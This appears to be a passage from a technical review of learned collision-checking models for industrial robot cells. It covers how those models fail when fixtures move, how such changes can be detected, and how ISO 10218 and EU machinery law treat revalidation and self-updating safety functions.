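Fastron can still lose correct predictions because, after each update, it discards every configuration that isn't a support point. Later corrections can then change the prediction at a discarded configuration, with nothing left in the training set to prevent it. For example, if an obstacle moves away and a support point with a score of 500 becomes free, the correction lowers its weight by 501. This also lowers the scores of similar configurations, including some that may still collide. The remaining support points and new samples limit these errors, but Das and Yip do not measure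 this effect separately.

Replay systems also have to choose which images to keep. *LAPS* (2026) notes that a buffer of recent images fills with near-duplicates when the robot stands still, and that a buffer of fixed size may discard useful older views. With a camera bolted to a cell's fence, a buffer of recent images would always fill with near-duplicates. *OREN* (2025) stores a new image only when the visible surface has changed enough since the last stored image, then trains on eight images chosen to cover as much of the scene as possible. A clamp that moves a few centimetres in front of a fixed camera changes very little of the visible surface, so *OREN* might never store an image of its new position.

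*Differentiable Composite Neural Signed Distance Fields for Robot Navigation* (2025) avoids relearning the whole room by using separate distance fields for the background and for individual objects. It trains them in advance and combines their outputs while the robot moves. When a known object moves, the software only has to update that object's position. *CSSDF-Net* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model that takes measured obstacle points as input and needs no retraining for a new scene.

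## Giving the model the current scene, or checking exact geometry

Engineers can avoid retraining after every change by training one model that takes the scene as an input, or by checking for collisions directly against measured shapes. Both methods depend on a correct description of the cell at the moment the robot moves.

### Object positions as inputs

*Neural Collision Clearance Estimator for Batched Motion Planning* (Kew, Ichter and colleagues, 2019) describes ClearanceNet, an early scene-conditioned model. It takes the robot's joint angles and the positions of the objects that may move, and outputs the clearance. In one test cell, a seven-joint arm worked near three movable objects, so the input had 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 numbers. Kew and colleagues trained a network for each of five simulated environments, each on a million random combinations of robot pose and object positions. The networks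 were 91% to 96% accurate.

Moving one of the three objects changes three of the inputs, so ClearanceNet can predict the new clearance immediately. The input cannot represent a fourth object. The network also learned the objects' shapes during training, so if someone replaces a block with a taller one in the same position, the input stays the same and the prediction may be wrong.

### DeepCollide's claim about changing surroundings

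Guo, Goldfeder and colleagues (2023) say in *DeepCollide* that their network works in changing environments without explicit updates. Its only inputs are joint angles, which it converts to the positions of the robots' links. In the main test, three seven-joint arms stood among 25 cubes and spheres, so the network received 21 angles. When one arm moves, its angles change, and the network can predict whether the others would now hit it.

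None of the 21 inputs changes when someone moves a cube, so the claim holds only for the other arms. Guo and colleagues add the condition that a moving obstacle must be an input to the network. But their motivating example is a warehouse with no cameras, where the layout changes all day as packages come and go. DeepCollide would need new training data after each of those changes.

Training took about 19 seconds but used 30,000 labelled configurations. A real robot without a map would have to collect those by moving and sometimes hitting things. At one configuration per second, that would take more than eight hours. With the recommended settings, the network detected about 90% of collisions and correctly identified about 83% of free configurations.

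### CSSDF-Net: one obstacle point at a time

CSSDF-Net, by Chen and colleagues, takes the robot's joint angles q and the coordinates of one obstacle point p, such as a point measured by a depth camera. For a seven-joint arm, that makes ten numbers. The network doesn't need a list of known objects. The software runs it for every measured point and reports a collision if any result is negative.

The output is a distance in configuration space, not a clearance in centimetres. It estimates how far the joints would have to turn, in radians, before the robot touched the point. If the robot already overlaps the point, the output is negative and estimates how far the joints would have to turn to stop overlapping it.

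Suppose a one-joint arm is a bar 1 m long and 10 cm wide, and a thin pin stands 80 cm from the pivot in the 90° direction. The bar touches the pin when the joint angle q is between about 86.4° and 93.6°. At q = 60°, the bar can turn another 26.4° before touching the pin, so the correct output is 0.46 radians. At q = 90°, it must turn 3.6° to get free, so the correct output is −0.06 radians.

Chen and colleagues prepared the training data without using any particular scene. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes and recorded which sampled configurations put part of the robot in each cube. For any obstacle point, the resulting table gives the colliding configurations, and the program can then find the distance from any other configuration to the edge of that set. Balancing the numbers of colliding and free samples reduced the average error from 0.126 to 0.103 radians, and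 adding samples close to the collision boundary reduced it further, to 0.075.

An error of 0.075 radians is about 4.3°, which at the shoulder of an outstretched 1 m arm corresponds to 7.5 cm of hand movement. In the pin example, an error that large could make the value positive even for the deepest collision, at −0.06.

Among samples within 0.05 radians of the boundary, 8.4% were free configurations that the network classified as collisions. Chen and colleagues call this the false positive rate. They do not report how often the network classified collisions as free, which matters more for a safety monitor.

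The network evaluated 10,000 obstacle points in 2.1 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU) and 28.7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Both times are shorter than Fastron's average update time of 75 milliseconds for a seven-joint arm.

Chen and colleagues used CSSDF-Net to shorten and smooth paths for a seven-joint arm. Paths optimised without the network had a "collision risk" of 15.1%, compared with 0.56% for paths optimised with it. The original paths, from a sampling-based planner, were nearly twice as long as the optimised ones but had a risk of 0.27%. The paper describes this use of the network as "strictly guaranteeing safety", but the 0.56% risk contradicts that claim.

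Chen and colleagues also tested a controller that used new obstacle points 100 times a second while a person moved obstacles around the arm. The collision risk was 0.62% when the controller planned one step ahead and 4.83% when it planned 100 steps ahead. They attribute the increase to a growing mismatch between the controller's predictions and the latest measurements. CSSDF-Net does not model how obstacles move.

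### How a moved fixture appears in the input

If someone moves the pin from 90° to 120°, its coordinates in CSSDF-Net's input change from (0, 80) to about (−40, 69) cm. CSSDF-Net's output can therefore change without retraining, because the move is a covariate shift rather than the concept shift it would be for f(q).

A model given the current scene may still be wrong. ClearanceNet-style models are limited to the objects they were trained on. CSSDF-Net can represent any new fixture as a set of points, but it can make errors for combinations of joint angles and points that were rare in training, and for points outside the region covered in training.

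Using many points per object gives only limited protection against these errors. A colliding clamp may produce 200 measured points inside the robot, and one negative output is enough for the software to report the collision. The network would be very unlikely to miss all 200 if its errors were independent, but neighbouring points have nearly the same coordinates, so their errors are likely to be similar.

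Sensors cause a different problem. If a machine hides the clamp from the camera, the software receives the same points as if the clamp weren't there. The same input then has two possible correct answers, which is concept shift again. Chen and colleagues list sensor noise, partly hidden scenes and calibration errors as future work.

CSSDF-Net does not take the robot's shape as an input either. Its training table came from one robot's geometry, so a longer gripper requires a new table and a new network. SceneCollisionNet, which Soleymanzadeh and colleagues also describe, takes one point cloud for the arm and another for its surroundings, so an engineer could in principle add a held part to the arm's point cloud.

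### VLPSA: a safety function from the current map

Some recent systems calculate a new safety function from each map of the scene, without a learned collision model. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes one that corrects the commands of a vision-language-action model before they reach the arm, as WBAG does.

VLPSA first divides the workspace into small cells and uses sensor data to mark each one as free or occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free space:

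∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The same equation describes the temperature in a heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. The solution h is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at the obstacles. Between two parallel walls 1 m apart, for example, a suitable f gives h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance from one wall in metres.

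The filter checks h at hundreds of points on the surface of the robot and requires each point to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 1 per second, a point between the two walls may approach a wall 10 cm away at no more than about 11 cm per second, and a wall 1 cm away at no more than about 1 cm per second. The filter picks the joint speeds closest to the original command that meet this condition at every point. To protect the surface between the points, VLPSA enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points.

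Finer maps take longer to process. For a workspace 2.4 m across, a full cycle took 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cells and 6.5 milliseconds with 3 cm cells. Wilkinson and colleagues combined a coarse map of the whole workspace with a fine map of the task area, which took 8.5 milliseconds on a fast GPU. On their real robot, the software updated h 40 times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 4 cm between updates.

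The VLPSA tests covered 1,600 simulated episodes of tabletop tasks among obstacles. The comparison filter guards only the gripper and represents the most likely obstacle as a single ellipsoid.

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Gripper only | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
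| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as the gripper-only filter, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Most of its advantage disappeared when it did not protect the held object.

VLPSA still had collisions in 8.8% of episodes, although the simulated sensors had no noise. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these to obstacles the sensors never observed, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts with invisible parts of the simulated shapes, which sometimes pushed the arm off its commanded motion. Their safety proof requires the map to cover every obstacle completely, so it does not apply to obstacles the sensors miss.

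The software also deletes points very close to the arm, because they probably belong to the arm. It clears the space around the object to be picked up and around its destination, since the robot has to touch both. A hand in either area could disappear from the map. A real Franka arm completed two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but Wilkinson and colleagues do not report a collision rate for real hardware.

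### A filter that follows one moving hazard

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describes a simpler filter that can run on a laptop. It represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the hazard as a sixth. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and a detector locates it in the camera images. The software tracks the object's movement across the image and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid four times a second. It assumes that the object stays at the same height and doesn't turn much.

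Before each command, the filter looks for a plane that separates each arm ellipsoid from the hazard and changes the command as little as possible to preserve that separation. Across six simulated conditions, it reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share completed without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%.

A "collision" here means the hazard moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been, which can happen without the robot touching it. The rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17% when counting only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard.

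Agarwal also tested how much better information would help. In this comparison, the hazard moved 30 cm during the task.

| Information about the hazard | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Position frozen at the start | 30.29% |
| Camera shape and tracked motion | 22.44% |
| Camera shape and true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% |

Perfect information would therefore prevent only about a fifth of the collisions that remain with tracking. The design itself does not protect the upper arm or elbow, only approximates how the links will move, and leaves the hazard's speed out of its safety condition. When no command satisfies that condition, the software executes the original, unfiltered command, whereas a safety monitor should stop the arm.

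Agarwal also tested the effect of an outdated position by moving the hazard but leaving its ellipsoid where it was. The filter kept 82% of its benefit after a 2.5 cm move but only 28% after a 5 cm move.

In a small physical test, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

With stationary hazards, collisions occurred in 27.0% of simulated episodes using Agarwal's filter and 8.8% using VLPSA. The two papers count collisions differently, but they report similar rates for the same gripper-only filter (30.75% and 27.0%), so much of the gap between the newer filters is probably real. One likely reason for the gap is that VLPSA maps every visible obstacle, while Agarwal's filter guards against one named object.

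### A learned term that can only reduce the distance

A geometric distance does not show whether the robot can still stop in time. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, adds a learned correction for this:

V = c − r, with r ≥ 0

Here c is the measured distance to the nearest observed obstacle, and r is the network's estimate of how much the robot's motion reduces its safety. The network's final layer cannot produce a negative r, so V never exceeds c. If the robot is inside an observed obstacle, c is negative, so V is also negative and the position counts as unsafe, however badly the network is trained.

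Suppose a moving hand is 5 cm from a fixture and needs 6.7 cm to stop. The correct r is 6.7, which gives V = −1.7, so a collision is unavoidable. If the network instead predicts r = 2, V is 3 and the robot's state wrongly counts as safe. The construction prevents an observed obstacle from being classified as free space, but it does not guarantee enough room to brake.

It doesn't help with unseen obstacles either. Derajić separately requires that the robot always be able to avoid whatever its sensors have not yet detected. For the UR5 arm in the earlier calculation, a person walking at 1.6 m/s must not be able to emerge from behind a machine less than 53.5 cm away.

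An engineer could use the same idea with a static collision model. Let f(q) be its predicted clearance and s(q) the clearance calculated from current sensor data. The monitor then uses the smaller value:

min(f, s) = s − max(0, s − f)

The subtracted term is never negative, so the right-hand side has Derajić's form, and even an outdated f can't cancel a warning from the sensors. But after someone removes a fixture, f will keep causing false alarms in the empty space until engineers retrain it.

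This hybrid works for a moved clamp only if the sensor check includes everything in view. Some designs use a static model for the fixtures and an online check for moving objects only. A clamp that someone moved overnight is stationary when the robot starts in the morning, so that check would miss it.

### Which errors an exact check catches

Kew and colleagues' planner uses ClearanceNet to find a path quickly, then checks the path with an exact geometric checker and repairs any part that collides. With two arms around a model robot, it needed about 500 exact checks per plan on average, compared with 14,500 for a planner that used only the geometric checker. Average planning time fell from 2.8 to 1.6 seconds.

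The exact check catches the network's mistakes about the scene in the checker's files, but not mistakes in the files themselves. Let B again be the share of all poses that a change has newly blocked. If the checker still uses the old drawing, all of those poses pass the check, so up to B of all poses remain false-safe. When the one-link arm's post moved by 20°, the only real collisions were at newly blocked poses, so an exact check with the old drawing would miss every collision.

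| Situation | Learned model f(q) alone | Exact check with old drawing | Exact check with current scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges a thin clearance | missed | caught | caught |
| A visible clamp has moved | missed | missed | caught |
| An unmoved fixture is hidden from the sensors | usually caught | caught | missed |
| The gripper holds a part nobody has entered | missed | missed | missed |
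| A person steps in after the check | missed | missed | missed |

The drawing and the scan fail in different situations, so a monitor can check against both and stop the arm if either check predicts a collision. This doesn't solve the problems in the last two rows, which require correct robot geometry and repeated checks with an allowance for movement.

An outdated map also undermines X-Safe and the simulator check that Jafarian and colleagues advise for the UR5 rules.

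### The simplex architecture

A simplex architecture pairs a fast but less reliable controller with a simpler, trusted one. Decision software lets the fast controller run as long as its output stays within limits that still allow the trusted controller to recover. Engineers then have to certify only the trusted controller and the decision software.

Ionescu (2021), in *Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Safe, Real-Time Robot Path Planning*, applied this to a six-joint arm. A small neural network chooses a curved path for the tool around an obstacle, and the software tests the path against a box around the obstacle's sensed position. If the path fails, the robot uses one from a simple search program. Ionescu's version chooses again for every path, whereas the original simplex design, once it switches to the trusted controller, stays with it until the next restart or upgrade.

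The test checks whether each corner of the box satisfies

|x/a|ⁿ + |y/b|ⁿ < 1

Here a is half the distance between the start and the target, b is the height of the curve, and the exponent n sets its shape. Suppose a is 50 cm, b is 30 cm and n is 2. A corner 20 cm from the midpoint and 20 cm high gives 0.60, so it lies under the curve. A corner at the same height but 40 cm from the midpoint gives 1.08, so the path fails the check and the robot uses the fallback.

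This test is quick and exact, but it covers only the tool's path. Ionescu's method does not check the positions of the other joints, so the elbow could still hit something. The design therefore also relies on physically restricting access to the robot.

The software retrains the network on cases that fail the test. The network cannot learn from an obstacle that the sensor misses, because a path through that obstacle passes the test and is never added to the training data.

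In a fixed cell, the trusted fallback could be a controlled stop. The decision software would then have to use the stopping distance for the arm's current speed and load to trigger the stop while the arm still has room to brake.

### When a learned model is still worth having

Faster geometric checking weakens the case for using a learned collision model. *VAMP-MR* describes 256-bit registers that let one instruction process eight numbers, so a planner can check eight poses at once. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026) describes a further gain from spreading those eight poses along the whole movement.

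Suppose a movement has 64 poses and the arm collides from pose 30 to pose 34. A checker that tests the poses in order, eight at a time, finds the collision in the fourth group. If the first group instead contains poses 1, 9, 17, 25, 33, 41, 49 and 57, the checker finds the collision in that group, at pose 33.

These checkers represent the robot as a set of spheres. The checker can miss collisions if the spheres don't cover the whole robot, and spheres that are too large cause false alarms. A GPU can check far more poses at once, but sending data back and forth can cancel much of the gain when a planner makes many small requests.

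Some published speed-ups for learned models also depend on comparison with a slow geometric check. Kew and colleagues report that ClearanceNet was up to 845 times as fast as a geometric checker when a GPU processed large batches. Guo and colleagues point out that some earlier comparisons, including this one, included the simulator's overhead in the time for the geometric check.

The 14,500 geometric checks in Kew and colleagues' two-arm test would take about 0.5 seconds at the 34 microseconds per check that Jiang and colleagues measured for a Panda arm. The learned planner needed 1.6 seconds. At the 246 microseconds Jiang and colleagues measured for a UR5 in a more crowded scene, the same checks would take 3.6 seconds. The robots and computers differ, so these figures show only that which method is faster depends on the scene and the checker.

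ClearanceNet took about 90 minutes to prepare and saved 1.2 seconds per plan in that test. If the robot had to wait during training, it would need about 4,500 plans to make up the lost time. A cell that gets a new kind of fixture every eight-hour shift would have to plan a new path every 6.4 seconds to recover that time within the shift.

A monitor that checks one pose 1,000 times a second has even less to gain, as the comparison with Fastron showed. Even at 246 microseconds per check, FCL would use only about a quarter of one processor core.

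Learned models remain useful when a planner needs thousands of answers at once, or when engineers have collision samples but no geometry. They can also replace calculations that are much slower than a collision check, such as Derajić's correction for braking and steering, which takes seconds to calculate exactly even for a simple robot. But Derajić tested the method on ground and flying robots with at most 13 state variables, and a seven-joint arm has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint.

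## Detecting that the cell has changed and approving it again

Retraining a collision model, giving it a new scene or checking exact geometry only helps if someone knows that the cell has changed. Joint angles alone cannot reveal this change, either to the model or to a separate detector, so the cell's fixtures, tools and parts must be measured separately.

| Method | What it detects | Resolution | What it misses |
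|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scan compared with the training layout | moved, added or removed surfaces | about 2 cm in the example below | hidden surfaces and thin objects |
| Probe poses | changes that alter the correct answer | 1% of poses with about 300 probes | anything absent from the new geometry |
| Position switches | a fixture that has left its seat | often about a millimetre, at the switch | added objects and fixtures without switches |
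| Tool and payload identification | a different tool or a different weight | one code per tool; weight depends on the sensor | a bent tool or a light, long part |
| Layout records | changes that someone entered | any change to the files | changes that nobody entered |

### Comparing a scan with the training layout

Suppose a laser scanner stands 5 m from a fixture and measures points 0.2° apart. Neighbouring points on the fixture are about 1.7 cm apart, so a rod 1 cm thick can stand between them and not appear in the scan.

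Measurement noise sets a second limit on detection. If each distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and the software flags every point more than 2 cm from its expected surface, about 6 in 100,000 points on unchanged surfaces will be flagged by chance. The software therefore has to flag only clusters of points, which makes small objects harder to find. If someone bumps the scanner and turns it by 0.1°, everything 5 m away appears to shift by another 9 mm.

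Direction matters too. A smooth rail that slides 3 cm along its own length looks different only at its two ends.

The reference for each new scan should be the geometry that produced the training labels, not an earlier scan. If the labels came from a drawing, and a fixture was already 3 cm from its drawn position at the first scan, later scans will match the first and the error will go unnoticed. The reference also has to stay fixed. Software that replaces it after every "unchanged" scan would miss a fixture that moves 2 mm a day, which after 20 days would be 4 cm from its position in the training geometry.

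Scans made for another purpose may be too coarse to detect small changes. The monitor in Kim and colleagues' motor factory sorted its points into 5 cm grid cells, so it could miss a clamp that had moved 3 cm. In Agarwal's simulations, a 5 cm error in a hazard's position removed most of the safety filter's benefit.

Engineers can match the scan's sensitivity to the model's safety margin. If the scan reliably detects every move of more than 2 cm, the monitor needs a 2 cm margin for smaller moves, plus an allowance for the model's error. For PI-UDF, whose average error near contact is 2.33 cm, the total would be well over 4 cm.

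### Probe poses

A scan can show that a clamp has moved 3 cm, but not whether the model's predictions are now wrong. To find out, engineers can compare the old and new geometric labels of a random set of probe poses.

If the change flipped a share s of all labels, the chance that n random probes include at least one flipped label is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes n ≈ 3/s probes, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The last column counts only the time for the new labels, at the 246 microseconds per check that Jiang and colleagues measured for a UR5 arm.

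| Share of labels flipped | Probes for a 95% chance of detection | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (the one-link arm's post moves 20°) | 26 | 6 ms |
| 5.6% (the post moves 5°) | 53 | 13 ms |
| 1% | 299 | 74 ms |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.7 s |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7.4 s |

Checking is fast enough that there is little reason to stop at 300 probes. Engineers should also draw new probes for each check, because a fixed set that misses a change will miss it every time.

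Comparing clearances finds changes with fewer probes than comparing labels. When the one-link arm points at 100°, it is free both before and after the post moves from 60° to 80°, so its label stays the same. But its clearance falls from about 44 cm to 20 cm, so this one probe is enough to detect the move. It is also worth checking the poses in the robot's program, because a flipped label matters more there than at a pose the arm never visits.

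The Technical University of Munich (TUM) has proposed a similar check in a concept called AutoSafety. After a change, the software simulates the robot's path in the system's actual configuration to find any new collision points.

All of these checks depend on the new geometry. If the scanner does not detect a clamp, the probes will not detect it either. An arm could instead measure gaps directly by moving slowly to poses near each fixture with a distance sensor on its hand. At five seconds a pose, 299 probes would take 25 minutes.

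### Switches, tool codes and records

A position switch closes when a fixture is in its proper place. It can detect much smaller movements than a scanner can, but only at the point where it touches the fixture. If a fixture 60 cm long turns 2° about the end with the switch, the far end moves 2.1 cm, but the switch may stay closed. A second switch at the far end would open. Neither switch would detect a toolbox left on the table or a taller clamp with the same base.

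A tool changer can read a code from each gripper and block motion if the code doesn't match the collision model in use. The code stays the same if a finger bends or someone bolts on an extension, so this check misses those changes.

Payload identification measures a part's weight and centre of mass, but not the shape that a collision model needs. The 20 cm part from the earlier example sticks out 20 cm when the gripper holds it pointing outwards and 4 cm when it holds it crosswise, so the centre of mass shifts by 8 cm between the two grips. If the part weighs 2 kg and the hand is level, the torque at the wrist differs by about 1.6 N·m, which a good sensor should detect. The difference is only 0.04 N·m for a 50 g cardboard tube of the same size, which blocks just as many poses. Shan and Pham's results also suggest caution about estimates from motor current, because their payload identification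 made the predicted currents less accurate at three of six joints.

Engineers can tie each model version to one layout, for example by storing a checksum of the cell's geometry files with the model. If someone edits the files, the checksum no longer matches, and the controller can block the model until it is retrained. But if a worker moves a clamp in the physical cell and nobody updates the files, the checksum still matches and the change goes undetected.

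The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a similar limit. It requires a machine to identify its installed safety software and to collect evidence of changes to that software or its configuration. Moving a clamp by hand changes neither the software nor its configuration, so this evidence would not show the move.

### What an anomaly detector guarantees

A detector that uses cameras can react to a moved clamp because its input includes the scene. But engineers usually set its alarm threshold using only normal runs. This limits false alarms, as it does for the monitors calibrated on successful runs, but limiting misses requires data from changed cells. Suppose normal runs score between 0 and 10 and the threshold is 9.5. If a moved clamp always scores 9 and new paint on the wall always scores 20, the detector will always miss the clamp and always catch the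 paint, even though the false-alarm guarantee is the same in both cases.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* shows how much the miss rate can vary. It compares detectors on recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. It sets every threshold the same way, using seven normal runs and a target of at most 15% false alarms.

| Anomaly score | Normal runs classified correctly | Failed runs detected |
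|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of a model that predicts the next camera images | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Error in reconstructing the current state | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 64.7% | 25.3% |

The best detector missed about 5% of failures and the worst of these three missed about 75%, although all had the same nominal guarantee. Two of them also exceeded the false-alarm target, which the study attributes to the small number of normal runs.

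Even the best result is weak evidence about detecting changes to fixtures. There were only nine failed runs, so a detector that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 28%. The main failure was a dropped cable. Harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may also set off the alarm, according to the paper.

Testers have to change the cell on purpose to bound the detector's miss rate. They could move clamps, add boxes and swap grippers, and count how often the detector fails to respond. About 300 independent changes without a miss would bound the rate at 1% for the kinds of change they tried.

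### What ISO 10218 validates

ISO 10218 has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which it treats as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the robot after an integrator has built it into a cell.

Neither part's table of contents lists a separate clause on modifying a finished cell. The closest heading is "Change or addition of component parts", in Part 1's list of topics for the robot's instruction handbook.

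The argument for repeating the checks is that Part 2 covers the whole robot application, including workpieces and supporting equipment, from design through operation and maintenance to disposal. It has clauses on validating guards, protective devices and the settings of safety functions, and on setting the payload and the tool centre point (the reference point on the tool that the controller moves). A longer workpiece or a moved clamp changes the application, so the earlier validation no longer matches the cell.

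This reasoning does not give a minimum size for changes that require revalidation. A 1 mm move also changes the application, but no factory would revalidate a cell for that, so someone has to set a limit.

### Substantial modification under EU law

The EU regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the older Machinery Directive. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after a machine has entered the market or service, that meets three conditions:

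- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The change requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. It has to assess the machine again and declare that it conforms.

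Suppose a fitter moves a clamp 10 cm, and the learned monitor now misses collisions with it. If those collisions could injure someone, the risk has increased. But the manufacturer may have foreseen the change, since many clamps are meant to be moved. The third condition is probably not met either, because the remedy is to retrain a model, not to add a guard. The move can therefore make the monitor unreliable without being a substantial modification. In that case, the regulation does not require a formal reassessment, although the employer still has a general duty to keep the equipment safe.

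The old directive was even less clear. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* describes considerable doubt among users about whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The European Commission is writing a legally non-binding guide to the new regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a consultancy's running account of that work, lists four chapters published by November 2026, none of which covers substantial modification.

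### How the rules treat learned safety functions

The European Union reserves its strictest approval route for a short list of products. The list includes safety components and systems built into machines if they ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers of these products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

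A safety monitor based on Fastron would fit this description because Fastron retrains itself while the robot works. The 23 rules for the UR5 probably would not, because they stay fixed after training. In *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG reads the list more broadly and concludes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs a notified body, but the regulation's wording is narrower. The Commission's guide may settle the question, but IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

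Even a fixed model may need outside approval. A second list covers devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that count as evidence of compliance) covering all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet.

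In July 2026, the European Union passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that places the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery under the machinery regulation instead of applying them directly through the AI Act. The Commission must write these requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards cover these requirements, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

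KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that works on safety standards, says the change was contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that AI safety components in machinery will have no directly applicable rules on matters such as data governance until the new requirements arrive. This gap matters for learned collision models because their errors depend heavily on which poses the engineers sampled.

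### Does revalidation make the static-cell assumption harmless?

Jafarian and colleagues argue that changes to the cell already trigger formal revalidation. This holds for a planned change, such as a new machine, where engineers draw the new layout, label new poses and test the new rules before the robot starts again.

For other changes, the argument holds only if someone notices the change, reports it and judges it significant, and the revalidation then tests the collision model itself. If each of these four steps succeeded 90% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, the model would be tested after only about 66% of changes. In a cell with 50 changes a year, about 17 would go untested.

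Judging whether a change is significant may be the weakest step. A fence protects people wherever the clamps inside it are, so safety engineers have had little reason to worry about a clamp that moves 10 cm. With a learned monitor, the clamp's position becomes a safety setting because the monitor can be wrong if the clamp moves. People who still judge changes by the old criteria will approve some that make the monitor wrong.

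The time needed to approve a cell again also discourages workers from reporting changes. Jafarian and colleagues write that teaching and validating robot paths can take days to weeks per cell, and that engineers must repeat the work whenever the workspace changes. A worker who can fix a bad weld by moving a clamp slightly therefore has a reason not to report the move.

Clear limits would help workers decide when to retrain the model by measuring rather than relying on judgement. The cell's instructions could require retraining after any fixture moves more than 2 cm, after any tool change, and before the robot handles a part longer than those in the training data.

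Accident data does not show how often unreported changes cause harm. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a trade association's report on an EU expert meeting in April 2026, records that participants wanted to separate accidents caused by poor design from those caused by misuse or unforeseeable behaviour, and noted limits in the EU-level data. Identifying accidents that followed an unreported layout change would require even more detailed data. Inspectors could measure unreported changes directly by scanning a random sample of working cells and comparing each one with its approved layout. If 100 sampled cells all matched, up to about 3% of all cells could still differ.

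### When the model changes itself

A self-updating model doesn't have to wait for revalidation, but the version in use is no longer the version that engineers tested.

If Fastron updated its model continuously, the next version would be ready before the test of the current one had finished. An update for a seven-joint arm takes 74.7 milliseconds on average, which gives about 48,000 versions an hour. Bounding the miss rate of one version at 0.1% requires about 3,000 colliding test poses without a miss. At 29.3 microseconds per geometric check, labelling those poses takes 88 milliseconds, even if every pose the tester draws is a colliding one.

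The European Union's requirements for control systems cover machines that learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the learning phase. A self-evolving system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep it for a year.

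The rules also require a five-year log of safety software versions uploaded after the machine enters service. The wording doesn't make clear whether retraining a model on the machine counts as an upload. If it does, Fastron would add 48,000 entries an hour to the log. The Commission's published chapter on control systems covers the log, but IBF Solutions doesn't list the limits on learning among the chapter's topics.

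A manufacturer could seek approval for the update procedure instead of for each version. The regulation could allow this, because the initial risk assessment has to include hazards foreseeable from a machine's intended evolution. The approval would cover the program that labels new poses, the tests an update has to pass, and what the robot does if an update fails. If a fixture has moved, the robot can stay still until a new version has passed 3,000 tests, but this isn't practical when the change is a person walking past.

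Another option is to let updates add restrictions but not remove them. The monitor calculates clearance from both the approved model and the latest update and uses the smaller value, as in the earlier hybrid of a static model and a sensor check. A bad update then cannot allow a pose that the approved model would have rejected, but it can still miss a clamp's new position. The clamp's old position keeps causing false alarms until an engineer approves a model without the clamp there.

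### Safety cases that change during operation

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. Engineers normally finish it before the system enters service. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) propose safety cases that stay under review while a collaborative robot works. They structure the argument around the standards for such robots and look for safety indicators that engineers can derive from the case and measure during operation. They examine how well engineers can monitor, assess and update the case for functions such as force limits, speed limits and hand-guiding.

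A similar case for a learned collision model could include the claim that the model misses less than 0.1% of collisions in layout 12. The evidence would be a test with 3,000 colliding poses, and one assumption would be that no fixture has moved more than 2 cm. A daily scan would be the indicator. If it showed a clamp 5 cm out of place, the claim would no longer be supported, and the robot would stop until engineers had retrained and retested the model.

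This would be harder to run than a safety case about speed or force, because sensors on the robot can measure those continuously but can't measure a collision model's miss rate. The scan only checks an assumption behind the claim, so if a clamp were hidden from the scanner, the case would still look sound.

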